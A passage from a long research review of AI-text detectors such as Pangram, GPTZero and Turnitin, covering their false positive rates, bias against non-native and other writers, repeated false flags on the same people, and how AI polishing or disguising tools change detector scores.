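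For the Bloomberg Businessweek investigation *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*, Davalos and Yin (2024) tested detectors on 500 application essays that Texas A&M University had received in the summer of 2022. They obtained the essays through a public records request. The essays had never been public, so detectors were unlikely to have trained on them. GPTZero and Copyleaks each flagged 1% to 2% of the essays, or 5 to 10, in some cases with near 100% certainty, so a detector's high confidence doesn't rule out a mistake. Turnitin declined to make its detector available for the test.

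Davalos and Yin also ran the two detectors on 305 essays from the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The detectors flagged about 9% of them. If the error rate had stayed between 1% and 2%, roughly 10% to 20% of those flags would have been wrong.

### Tests of newer detectors

By 2025 the best commercial detectors made far fewer errors. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and a free open-source classifier, RoBERTa, on 1,992 human passages written before 2020. Half were excerpts from old novels, and the rest were news articles, blogs, résumés and reviews. For each human passage, four AI models wrote a counterpart of similar length and content.

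To give every detector its best chance, the researchers chose the threshold with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. They did this separately for each genre, with these false positive rates:

| Human passages | Average length | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0% | 0.25% | 0.45% | 53% |
| Résumés | 790 words | 0% | 0.13% | 0% | 69% |
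| News articles | 460 words | 0.08% | 0.26% | 1.0% | 78% |
| Blogs | 199 words | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 65% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.75% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 52% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 31% |

All three commercial detectors did worse on short reviews than on long passages. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% and GPTZero's 3.3%, both on restaurant reviews. OriginalityAI rejected some of these passages as too short, so the researchers left it out of this comparison. Only about 160 human passages were this short, so a few mistakes could change these rates considerably.

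The thresholds in this comparison favor the detectors more than any institution could expect, because the researchers chose them using the test passages themselves. Pangram's ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. But with a threshold of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, so its low error rate did not depend on tuning the threshold to each genre. At that threshold, OriginalityAI flagged 0.11%, GPTZero 0.71% and RoBERTa 95%.

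Jabarian and Imas call the highest false positive rate that an institution will accept its "policy cap". For a cap of x, the institution looks for each detector's threshold τ that misses the least AI text without exceeding x on a set of known human texts:

$$\min_{\tau}\ \mathrm{FNR}(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{FPR}(\tau)\le x$$

When detectors could flag no more than 1% of human writing as AI, Pangram missed up to 0.3% of the text from any of the four AI models, GPTZero up to 2.9% and OriginalityAI up to 13.7%. When the cap was 0.5%, Pangram's highest miss rate barely changed, OriginalityAI missed up to 23%, and GPTZero missed all of the AI text.

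GPTZero's performance collapsed under a 0.5% cap on false flags because it wrongly flagged the same 0.71% of human passages, about 14 of 1,992, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The cap allows only about 10, so GPTZero could meet it only by flagging nothing. Exceeding the cap by about four passages turned an excellent result into a useless one. An institution that applies a cap to a small sample could therefore reject a good detector, or accept a worse one, by chance. The sample is also too small to test the strictest cap in the paper, 0.01%, because a single false flag among 1,992 passages is already 0.05%.

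A cap also holds only for texts like those the institution used to set it. This test included no student essays, and all its passages came from public datasets that detector developers could also have used.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) comes closer to the conditions at a university. It uses 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each application included five essays, mostly of 250 to 500 words, which applicants were required to write themselves. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the thousands of private essays from the first three years almost certainly contain no chatbot text. A few applicants could have used earlier language models, but the researchers assume that such use was negligible.

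Pangram and GPTZero both sort texts into "AI", "mixed" and "human", and GPTZero adds a confidence level. An institution has to decide which labels to treat as flags. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly error rates for 2020 to 2022.

| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, "AI" only | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
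| GPTZero, "AI" with any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed" with any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Under the strictest rule, each detector wrongly flagged at most 3 essays in 1,000. Counting "mixed" results and accepting any level of confidence raised GPTZero's error rate per essay about tenfold in the first two years. Pangram's rate rose at least as sharply once "mixed" counted. In 2022 the looser rule would have flagged nearly one applicant in eight, all presumably honest. The choice of which labels to count affected the error rate far more than the choice between these two detectors, so a university that treats "mixed" as grounds for suspicion will wrongly suspect many more people.

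The applications also allow a rough check on whether the same people tend to be falsely flagged repeatedly. If errors had occurred at random at Pangram's 2022 rate of 2.8% per essay, about 13% of applicants with five essays would have had at least one false flag. The actual figure was 11.9%, which works out at about 1.2 false flags per affected applicant. Repeated flags would therefore have been better evidence here than a single flag. That might not be true for a student who hands in the same kind of lab report every week.

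In the 2025 applications, GPTZero labelled 29.4% of essays as AI-written with high confidence. If its false positive rate was still no higher than 0.3%, at most about 1 in 100 of those flags was wrong. That share is low partly because the detector was accurate and partly because so many applicants used AI.

Isley and colleagues also tested five admissions officers on the same task. The officers rated up to 100 essays from 2023 and 2024 on a scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". GPTZero had classed half of the essays as AI and half as human. The officers' AUROC was 0.70, so they would rank a random AI essay as more AI-like than a random human one about 70% of the time. Of the essays that they thought were probably AI, GPTZero had classed 67.8% as AI. The published figures imply that the officers suspected AI in about a third of the essays that GPTZero had classed as human.

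No one knows which of these essays AI wrote, so the 0.70 measures the officers' agreement with GPTZero, and any mistakes in its labels affect that score. One officer also gave nearly every essay the same rating. Still, GPTZero's error rate on the older essays was so low that its mistakes can't explain much of the disagreement. An admissions office that relied on its readers' judgment would probably suspect many more honest applicants than one that used the detector's strictest label.

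Two smaller checks of Pangram also found few false positives. Reagle (2026), in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, ran it on 278 reading responses that students in a communication course had written before ChatGPT's release. Pangram rated all of them as human, although with so few texts the true error rate could still be about 1%. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran it on 5,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. Pangram flagged one, a rate of 0.02%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0005% to 0.11%. That interval includes both the company's claimed rate of 1 in 10,000 and a rate ten times higher.

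### From tests to everyday use

Medical researchers distinguish between a drug's efficacy, how well it works in a controlled trial, and its effectiveness, how well it works in ordinary patients. In *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix*, Requarth applies this distinction to Pangram, accepting that it is efficacious, since independent tests broadly confirm its maker's claims, but arguing that its effectiveness is unknown. Institutions use detectors on texts, and in ways, that the tests don't cover.

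Even good detectors make more mistakes on texts under 100 words, and product reviews, discussion posts and short homework answers are often that short. Turnitin still refuses English documents with fewer than 300 words of prose, and warns that results just above that limit are mostly "all or nothing". With so little text, its model can't compare overlapping segments, so it may label a partly AI-written document as entirely AI-generated.

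Genre also affects how often detectors flag human writing, so tests on personal statements, journal abstracts and old novels are a poor guide to results on the summaries and lab reports that make up much of a student's work. Turnitin says its false positives can include text that repeats itself, varies little in structure or paraphrases without developing new ideas. Many summary assignments ask for roughly this kind of writing.

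Researchers also prepare texts more carefully than instructors do. Before running the detectors, Isley and colleagues removed formatting marks, headers and copied essay questions from the applicants' files. This changed the label on 1,015 essays (2.7% of the total), 865 of them from AI to non-AI. Some of those 865 may have contained AI writing, because they came from all six years. But an instructor who uploads a file that still includes the assignment question could get a flag that has little to do with the student's writing.

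An instructor who is unsure about one result may try several detectors, which raises the chance of a false flag. Nakajima and Mizuno measured this effect with 23 detectors of their own, each trained on abstracts that a different language model had rewritten. Each detector's threshold allowed a false positive rate of about 1%, but at least one detector flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A stricter threshold for the whole group brought the rate back to about that of a single detector, but an instructor who tries several detector websites can't make that adjustment.

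Each detector can miss text from a new model, which makes it tempting to run many. In the same study, detectors trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of the abstracts that its newer Muse-Glimmer model had rewritten. Pangram also missed most of these abstracts. Vendors therefore have to keep updating their products, and an update that catches more AI text may also flag more human text. Turnitin says it tests every new version on more than 700,000 papers from before ChatGPT to keep the false-positive rate under 1%. Independent tests take months to publish, and by then the vendor may have replaced the version tested. Nakajima and Mizuno conclude that institutions should treat a detector's accuracy as provisional and check it again whenever a new language model comes out.

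Researchers would need recent texts that are certainly human to settle the doubt that Bassett and colleagues raised about students who have absorbed the style of AI text. Such texts are scarce, and old papers can't replace them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) illustrates the difficulty in a test of published research abstracts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of the originals from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. The increase could come from authors who used AI, from human writing that now resembles AI text, or from both, and nobody can separate the two without knowing how the authors worked.

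Comparing good detectors with each other doesn't establish how often they flag human writing either. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written texts from the RAID benchmark, and neither flagged any. They then tested both on 105 recent articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content. After the researchers sorted the "mixed" results into AI or human, the two detectors disagreed on 19 articles. At least one detector was wrong about each of these, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the mistake was a false flag or a miss.

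Requarth mainly complains that nobody seems to be collecting the missing data. Substack, the newsletter platform, has added Pangram to its service and lets writers dispute a result, but Requarth knows of no plan by either company to estimate error rates from actual use. Drug manufacturers, by comparison, have to report adverse events for as long as a drug is on sale. An error rate couldn't be calculated from the number of disputes alone, since some honest writers never complain and some who used AI do. A university could estimate error rates more easily than Substack because it can test the detector on essays from supervised exams, although these differ from coursework.

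### Which criticisms from 2023 still hold

The most common criticism of detectors in 2023, that they often flag human writing, was true of many tools at the time. OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged 9% of the human texts in its own challenge set, and Weber-Wulff and colleagues judged GPTZero unsuitable for academic use. The criticism no longer holds for the best commercial detectors on ordinary English prose of a few hundred words or more. On the admissions essays, GPTZero's strictest label was wrong at most 0.3% of the time. The two GPTZero results aren't directly comparable because the texts differ, but a change of test can't plausibly explain a fall from 50% to 0.3%.

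Universities have been slow to reflect this in their guidance. Northern Illinois University, whose teaching centre advises against detectors, cites Bloomberg's result and estimates that a 1% error rate would produce 223,500 false flags on the 22.35 million essays that American first-year students might write in a year. At the 0.02% rate that Pangram achieved on the PNAS abstracts, there would be about 4,500. The 223,500 figure is still a reasonable upper limit for Turnitin, which still promises only a rate "under 1%" and whose large-scale evidence comes from the company itself.

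Some experts reject detectors altogether. Mike Perkins, who studies academic integrity at British University Vietnam, calls them "not fit for purpose" in Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). In his own tests, detectors flagged human writing and missed AI text, and their accuracy fell further when someone had altered the AI text to seem human. His criticism about missed AI text still has force, as Muse-Glimmer shows. His criticism about false flags is out of date for the strongest products, though it may still hold for some groups of writers, such as the non-native English speakers whose essays a 2023 Stanford study tested.

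The old criticism still fully applies to weak and free detectors. RoBERTa flagged about 90% or more of human passages at every fixed threshold that Jabarian and Imas tried, and it did badly even with a threshold chosen for each genre. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because such tools then miss too much AI text. When Nakajima and Mizuno limited four freely available detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, to a false positive rate of 1%, all four missed more than two-thirds of the abstracts that each language model had rewritten.

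Michigan Public also cites a poll in which more than 40% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used a detector during the previous school year. For an accused student, it matters a great deal which detector the teacher used, which version it was and whether the result was "AI" or "mixed". A teacher who reports only that "an AI detector" flagged the essay could have used one that wrongly flags one human text in a thousand or one that wrongly flags most of them.

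## Whether some writers are flagged more than others

Vanderbilt switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023, partly because of reports of bias against non-native speakers of English. A month earlier, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University had published the best-known evidence of such bias, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. Critics of detectors still cite the paper, although the tools it tested date from early 2023.

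### The TOEFL experiment

Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The essays came from a Chinese educational forum. For comparison, they used 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

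If the seven detectors had made their mistakes independently, all of them would have wrongly flagged about three essays at most, rather than 18. An instructor who checked one of those 18 essays with one detector and then with the other six would have got the same wrong answer each time.

Liang and colleagues attribute the errors to low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict the words in a text. People who are still learning English know fewer words and tend to choose common ones, which are easier to predict. A learner might call a problem "very big" where another writer would call it "intractable". Earlier research found that non-native writers use a less varied vocabulary and simpler grammar. The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged also had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

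To test this explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays so that they sounded more like a native speaker's. The essays' perplexity rose, the average false positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%, and only one essay was still flagged by seven detectors. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, perplexity fell and the average false positive rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

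Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs objects that the study counted essays as human after a chatbot had modified them (Emi, 2025, *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, where ESL means English as a second language). This is a good objection for the simplified American essays, since some of the new flags may have correctly detected ChatGPT's wording. It can't explain the TOEFL result, because ChatGPT's changes made those essays look more human.

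The difference in perplexity also appears in the work of more advanced writers. Liang and colleagues analysed 1,574 papers accepted at a 2023 machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review ratings. But they did not report how many of these abstracts a detector would flag, and a small difference in perplexity may not cause many more texts to be flagged.

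### What the critics and vendors replied

Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Turnitin, whose detector they had not tested, said that all of the TOEFL essays were under 150 words, less than half the length its software requires.

The two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as language, and people who practise for a language test often learn a standard essay structure. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI detection in Russian, argues that part of a measured gap between groups may come from the conditions under which a group usually writes. Native speakers who had drilled for the same exam might have written predictable essays too. The vocabulary experiment partly answers this objection, since it compared each essay with a reworded version of itself. Still,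 the 61.2% figure is a poor estimate of a university student's risk with a 2,000-word essay.

Turnitin responded with its own test, using texts by native and non-native writers from public collections that it had not used for training. It tested up to 2,000 texts from each group of writers at each of two lengths, 150 to 300 words and over 300 words. For the longer texts, Emi quotes false positive rates of 1.4% for non-native writers and 1.3% for native writers, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the shorter texts, the gap was larger and the error rates were significantly above Turnitin's 1% target.

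For the version of Turnitin in use at the time, this result rules out a gap anything like the one in the TOEFL experiment, but not a modest one. With 2,000 texts in each group, a statistical test will usually miss a difference of half a percentage point, so English learners could have been a third more likely than other students to be falsely flagged. Most of the non-native texts were short school-level tasks, because Turnitin found no comparable public collection of full-length university work.

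Emi reports a larger test of Pangram on 25,021 texts by English learners, none of which the company had used for training. Pangram flagged eight, or 0.032%. This is significantly higher than the company's general rate of 0.01%, although Emi says it isn't. At the general rate, a sample of this size would produce two or three false flags, and the chance of eight or more would be less than 1 in 200. Pangram may therefore be about three times as likely to falsely flag a learner's text as another text, but the risk is still only about 1 in 3,000 per text.

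Pangram also flagged none of Liang and colleagues' 91 TOEFL essays. GPTZero says it flags one of them (1.1%) and classes another 6.6% as possible AI content. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the essays have been public since 2023 and any vendor that wants to answer the Stanford study has a reason to make sure its product does well on them.

Researchers at ETS, which runs the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, found no language bias in a 2024 study of about 2,000 GRE essays by non-native speakers. They trained their own simple detectors on selected features, including perplexity, and did not test commercial products. Emi considers the set-up contrived, but concludes from it that a detector trained on enough non-native writing can avoid the bias.

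Pangram's training follows the same idea. The company includes text by non-native writers among its human examples and asks language models to write some of the AI examples "in the style of a nonnative English speaker". Simple vocabulary then appears in both sets, so the classifier can't use it to tell human text from AI text.

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) finds that trained detectors largely measure how typical a text is, as perplexity-based detectors do. This is a reason to doubt that training can remove the bias completely. If the finding is right, the property that puts some writers at a disadvantage also identifies AI text, and a developer can't stop measuring it without weakening the detector. But unequal scores don't have to produce unequal flags if the detector separates human and AI text widely enough, because its developer can then set the threshold well above the scores of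 both native and non-native writers.

### Larger tests of open detectors

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. It ran 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by students classified as English learners. All of the students went to American schools and wrote persuasive essays, so the groups were more alike than the Stanford ones. The analysis also accounted for each essay's length and perplexity and the student's gender, race and economic status.

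Most of the detectors rated learners' essays as more machine-like, but usually by a small margin. In four of the 16, the effect was statistically significant and large enough to matter by the researchers' criterion. The largest difference in average scores, 0.18, came from a version of a detector called DeTeCtive that was slightly worse than guessing at telling AI essays from human ones. For Desklib, the most accurate of the 16, the difference was 0.001. More accurate detectors tended to show less bias, although 16 is a small sample for establishing a pattern.

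Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), who work for the company that makes the writing assistant Grammarly, got a less reassuring result for Desklib in *BAID*, a benchmark for bias in detectors. In their test, Desklib wrongly flagged 23% of essays by English learners and 15% of those by other students. The essays came from one of the collections that Stowe and colleagues had also used.

The threshold probably explains much of this disagreement. Basu and colleagues used Desklib's default threshold. Stowe and colleagues first adjusted it on 1,000 sample texts similar to those in their study, and their accuracy figures imply that Desklib then flagged only about 2% of human-written essays. A rate that low leaves little room for differences between groups. A school that uses a free detector at its default settings is more likely to get results like those in *BAID*.

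### The same manuscripts before and after editing

Any difference in how often two groups of writers are flagged may be due to something other than language. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each text by a non-native writer with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. The 135,389 originals, mostly academic papers and application essays, came from Wordvice, an English editing service that employs one of the researchers. The company allowed its editors to use AI tools only to catch mechanical errors such as faulty punctuation.

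Professional editing should lower scores if detectors penalise non-native style, but it lowered them on some detectors and raised them on others. Among documents written before ChatGPT, editing reduced the share flagged by a classifier called MAGE from 21.9% to 8.9% and raised the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT from 24.7% to 30.1%. Heavier editing generally shifted a detector's scores further in the same direction, although the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes.

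The increase seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, who found that more native-sounding vocabulary made essays look more human. The two kinds of editing probably changed different things. ChatGPT replaced common words with rarer ones, which raised perplexity. A professional editor mainly corrects mistakes and awkward phrasing, which can lower perplexity because language models assign low probability to mistakes. Non-native writing can thus be more predictable than native writing in its vocabulary but less predictable in its grammar. Which effect is larger depends on the writer's level and the detector.

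Across the 13 detectors, the share of pre-ChatGPT originals flagged as AI ranged from 0% to 100%. These extremes need more caution because they depend on the threshold of 0.5 that the researchers applied to every detector. For the detector that uses average log-probability, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 148 under the study's conversion formula, and any text more predictable than that counts as AI. The average manuscript's score corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 20, so this detector would flag almost any competent prose.

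The 0% result for Binoculars may be equally uninformative. In the original method, a low ratio indicates machine text, but the formula that Park and colleagues print gives a low ratio a low AI score. Unless they had already inverted the ratio, they would have been flagging the most human-looking texts. The study's results on whether editing raises or lowers a score are sounder, because they don't depend on the threshold. But the study includes no native writers or commercial products, so it can't establish how large the language gap is in the detectors that universities buy.

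### Tests of commercial detectors

Evidence on commercial products is thinner, and much of it comes from the companies that sell them. Hadra and colleagues tested Turnitin and Originality on 192 texts: essays by students of English as a foreign language, texts by professional authors, AI-generated texts and mixtures. They report a borderline bias in Originality against the students (p = 0.058). If there were no real difference, one at least this large would still appear by chance about 6% of the time. The students were also less experienced writers than the professionals, so any difference might reflect experience rather than language.

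Two results for newer detectors suggest otherwise. Requarth describes a test in which researchers in Brussels ran Pangram on 40 master's theses that non-native English speakers had submitted to their faculty before 2019. Pangram flagged none. With only 40 theses, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 7%, and a thesis gives a detector far more text than a weekly assignment does. Isley and colleagues' larger study of admissions essays, which used GPTZero and Pangram, found no gap for international applicants. But many international applicants are native speakers, and those who apply to an American master's programme in public policy usually write English well.

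### Race, dialect, disability and autism

Researchers have studied other groups mainly with open detectors. Stowe and colleagues found little sign of racial bias when they analysed race alone. When they also considered language, seven detectors flagged essays by non-White English learners significantly more often than other essays, but only one did so for White learners. Sample size may explain part of this difference, because the collection held 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners, and a gap of the same size is harder to confirm in a smaller group. Most detectors were more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students and less likely to flag those by Black students.

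*BAID* covers 41 groups and contains 208,166 human texts, each with an AI counterpart. The table gives the share of human texts that each of its four detectors wrongly flagged.

| Writers or type of English | Desklib | E5-small | Radar | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 23% | 80% | 37% | 83% |
| Other students | 15% | 76% | 35% | 77% |
| Students with a disability | 19% | 81% | 35% | 74% |
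| Students without a disability | 16% | 63% | 34% | 85% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander students | 18% | 81% | 36% | 85% |
| Black students | 13% | 71% | 34% | 79% |
| White students | 14% | 79% | 35% | 83% |
| Singaporean English | 74% | 65% | 75% | 2% |
| African American English | 80% | 29% | 48% | 2% |
| Standard American English | 65% | 3% | 28% | 1% |

Most of these error rates are so high that no institution should use the detectors at their default settings for anybody. The gaps between groups also vary by detector, with students with a disability doing worse than others with E5-small but better with ZipPy. The large differences between dialects can't be separated from differences in text length and source. The three dialect samples come from separate collections, and the Singaporean texts are phone messages, which are so short that detectors do badly on them whoever writes them.

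Autistic people have also reported false accusations. One was a professor whose correspondents thought AI had written the professor's emails, and an autistic student later sued Adelphi University in New York over such an accusation. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) looked for a pattern behind these reports by comparing Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people with posts from 12 general forums of similar style, about 60,000 posts in all. OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Because posts in the autism forums were shorter, the researchers then cut every post to 300 words and discarded those that were too short, which changed the figures to 1.7% and 1.2%.

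The difference is statistically significant but amounts to four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts. Forum membership is only a proxy for autism, since some people who post in the autism forums aren't autistic and some who post elsewhere are. Chambers and Kelley argue that this mixing makes the groups look more alike, so the true gap may be larger. That is reasonable, but the forums also differ in subject matter, which could have widened the measured gap.

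They found no sign of Liang and colleagues' mechanism, because the posts in the autism forums had about the same perplexity as the others or slightly higher. The choice of detector makes the result even harder to generalise. A version of the same OpenAI model flagged 93% of the academic manuscripts in Park and colleagues' test, so its results on Reddit posts are weak evidence about essays and no evidence about current commercial products.

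A detector with the same error rates for every group can still lead to more accusations against one of them. Emi warns that a teacher who suspects non-native speakers of being less honest may check their essays more often, so they will receive more of the false flags. Non-native speakers may also be more likely to use ChatGPT to improve their English, so some of the difference in flags on recent work could reflect real AI use, whether or not the instructor allowed it.

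People may also treat groups unequally when no software is involved. In a survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Stowe and colleagues found that most detectors were less likely to flag Black students' essays. If both findings hold generally, the extra accusations against Black teenagers probably come from teachers' suspicions rather than from detectors.

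### Repeated errors on the same people

A detector with a low average error rate can still falsely flag the same few people repeatedly, and those people need not share a language or a diagnosis. Liam Dugan, a University of Pennsylvania doctoral student writing a dissertation on AI detection, told Requarth that most people might never get a false positive while others get a disproportionate share because they "just happen to write like AI". Requarth suspects that some combinations of genre, topic and style lie close to the boundary between human and AI text, and that no validation study has looked for them.

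Even a very accurate detector can repeatedly flag the same few students by mistake. Suppose a university's students submit ten essays each, 200,000 a year in total, and its detector has a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. It will produce about 20 false flags a year. These could fall on 20 students once each, or on four students five times each. The average rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, those four students have half their essays falsely flagged. If the average rate applied to every student, the chance of false flags on two essays in a row would be 1 in 100 million. For one of those four students, it is about 1 in 4.

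*False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (Za'rour and Altakhaineh, 2026) examined one academic who works in a second language and whose manuscripts had repeatedly been flagged. The researchers built a simple imitation of a detector that looks for five signs of predictability, including formulaic phrases and low perplexity. A version that flagged manuscripts where such signs were frequent flagged 62% of the writer's work. A stricter version, which required at least three of the signs to occur together, flagged 38%. The exercise illustrates how one person's consistent style can produce the same error many times. It doesn't reproduce any commercial detector, and it can't show how common such writers are, because the researchers chose this one for the earlier flags.

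Most tests can't show whether false flags cluster on particular writers, because they don't include several texts by the same person. Chambers and Kelley, for instance, kept only one post from each user so that no author would dominate the results. The admissions essays are an exception, with five per applicant, and the same applicant was rarely falsely flagged more than once.

### Which detectors have a language gap

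HEPI, a British higher education think tank, writes in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* that false positive rates are highest for students whose first language is not English. This is well established for the seven detectors from early 2023, at least on very short essays. It is also true of several of the open detectors that Stowe and colleagues tested, and of Desklib at its default threshold.

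The claim that detectors flag learners' writing more often than other people's no longer holds for all detectors. Pangram's error rate on learners' writing is so low that any gap has little practical importance. The largest test is the company's own, but the independent results agree with it. There is less evidence on GPTZero, but the admissions study suggests the same. Turnitin's own 2023 test makes a large gap unlikely on texts of 300 words or more, but does not rule out a small one. The evidence on Originality is too weak to show whether it has a gap.

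None of these studies compares native and non-native writers on Turnitin's October 2026 model, on Copyleaks or on most of the free detectors a teacher might find through a search engine. A university could run the comparison itself, but it would need about 2,300 supervised essays from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%.

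## What rewriting does to detector scores

Most of the error rates measured so far come from texts that either a person or a language model wrote from start to finish, but many students submit text that has been rewritten. Some write a draft and ask a chatbot to improve it, which can get their own work flagged. Others have a chatbot write the essay and then put it through a tool sold to make AI text pass as human, which can get it past the detector.

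### Polished drafts and disguised AI text

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame measured both effects on the same texts. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then produced three new versions of each: a rewrite based on the abstract alone, a rewrite based on the abstract and the full article, and a new abstract based on the article alone. The researchers scored every version with Pangram and GPTZero, counting a score of 0.5 or more as a flag. They then put all the texts through a commercial disguising tool and scored them again.

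| Share of abstracts flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Rewritten with the article at hand | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| New, from the article alone | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All three AI versions after disguising | 1.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

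Rewriting had the clearest effect on the older abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the originals but nearly two-thirds of the rewritten versions, and GPTZero's share rose to more than a third, although the ideas and the original draft were still the author's.

Disguising the text almost eliminated the flags and made the remaining ones useless as evidence. Among the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 3.3% of the disguised originals and 3.4% of the disguised AI versions.

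Karr and colleagues conclude that honest AI editing is more likely to be punished than disguised cheating, but they measured flags, not punishments. They also had to count the recent originals as human-written, although some of the authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent theology originals, compared with 2.1% in chemistry. The field's style can't fully explain the higher rate in theology, because Pangram flagged no theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

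Published abstracts are also a poor stand-in for student essays. These texts averaged about 180 words, too few for Turnitin to process. The study used only one model for rewriting and one tool for disguising, and nobody checked whether the resulting texts still described the research correctly.

The biggest limitation is that the prompt asked Gemini to rewrite the abstract to sound better and to make at least some changes, without limiting those changes to grammar. A student who accepts a few corrected commas has edited their text much less.

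### How much editing leads to a flag

Saha and Feizi (2025) tested smaller edits in *Almost AI, Almost Human*. They took 300 human texts from before chatbots were common, had five language models polish them by set amounts, and ran the results through 12 detectors. In one example of an "extremely minor" edit, GPT-4o mostly corrected the commas and capital letters in a diary entry. When Llama 2, an older and smaller model from Meta, made the extremely minor edits, Pangram flagged 42.6% of the texts and GPTZero flagged 64.7%.

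Those two figures probably overstate the danger of light editing, because Llama 2 seems to have edited more heavily than instructed. The researchers discarded polished texts whose meaning had drifted too far from the original. They kept 1,152 of the 1,200 versions that GPT-4o produced at four levels of editing, but only 744 of Llama 2's. Even so, detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of the texts that GPT-4o had minimally polished, depending on the detector. Every detector flagged more of the minimally polished texts than of the untouched ones.

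Most of these detectors did not flag heavily edited texts much more often than lightly edited ones. OpenAI's larger GPT-2 detector flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polishing and 52.0% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when a model had been told to change 1% of the words and 9.6% when it had been told to change 75%. An instructor could not have used either detector's results to tell a corrected draft from a rewritten one.

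The effect also differs between detectors. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) used general language models as detectors. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.2% on unpolished articles to 87% after Meta's Llama 3 polished a quarter of the text, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost almost half its accuracy on articles that Llama 3 had polished.

Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test of Turnitin, which estimates the percentage of a text written by AI. Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University submitted 81 essays with known amounts of AI text. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays. Its scores were often too high when AI had written 15% to 40% of the words, and consistently too low when AI had written 70% to 100%. Some of the overstatement may arise because Turnitin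 scores overlapping passages, so AI writing can raise the score of the human sentences next to it. Turnitin's Josh Johnston replied that the scores still rose with the amount of AI text, and that artificially mixed essays may differ from real ones. Both points are fair, but a university that allowed, say, 25% AI text could not enforce that limit with these scores.

Developers are now trying to measure editing directly. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates, word by word, how much of a text AI has edited (the scope, Q) and how heavily (the intensity, M), and multiplies them:

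$$S = Q \times M$$

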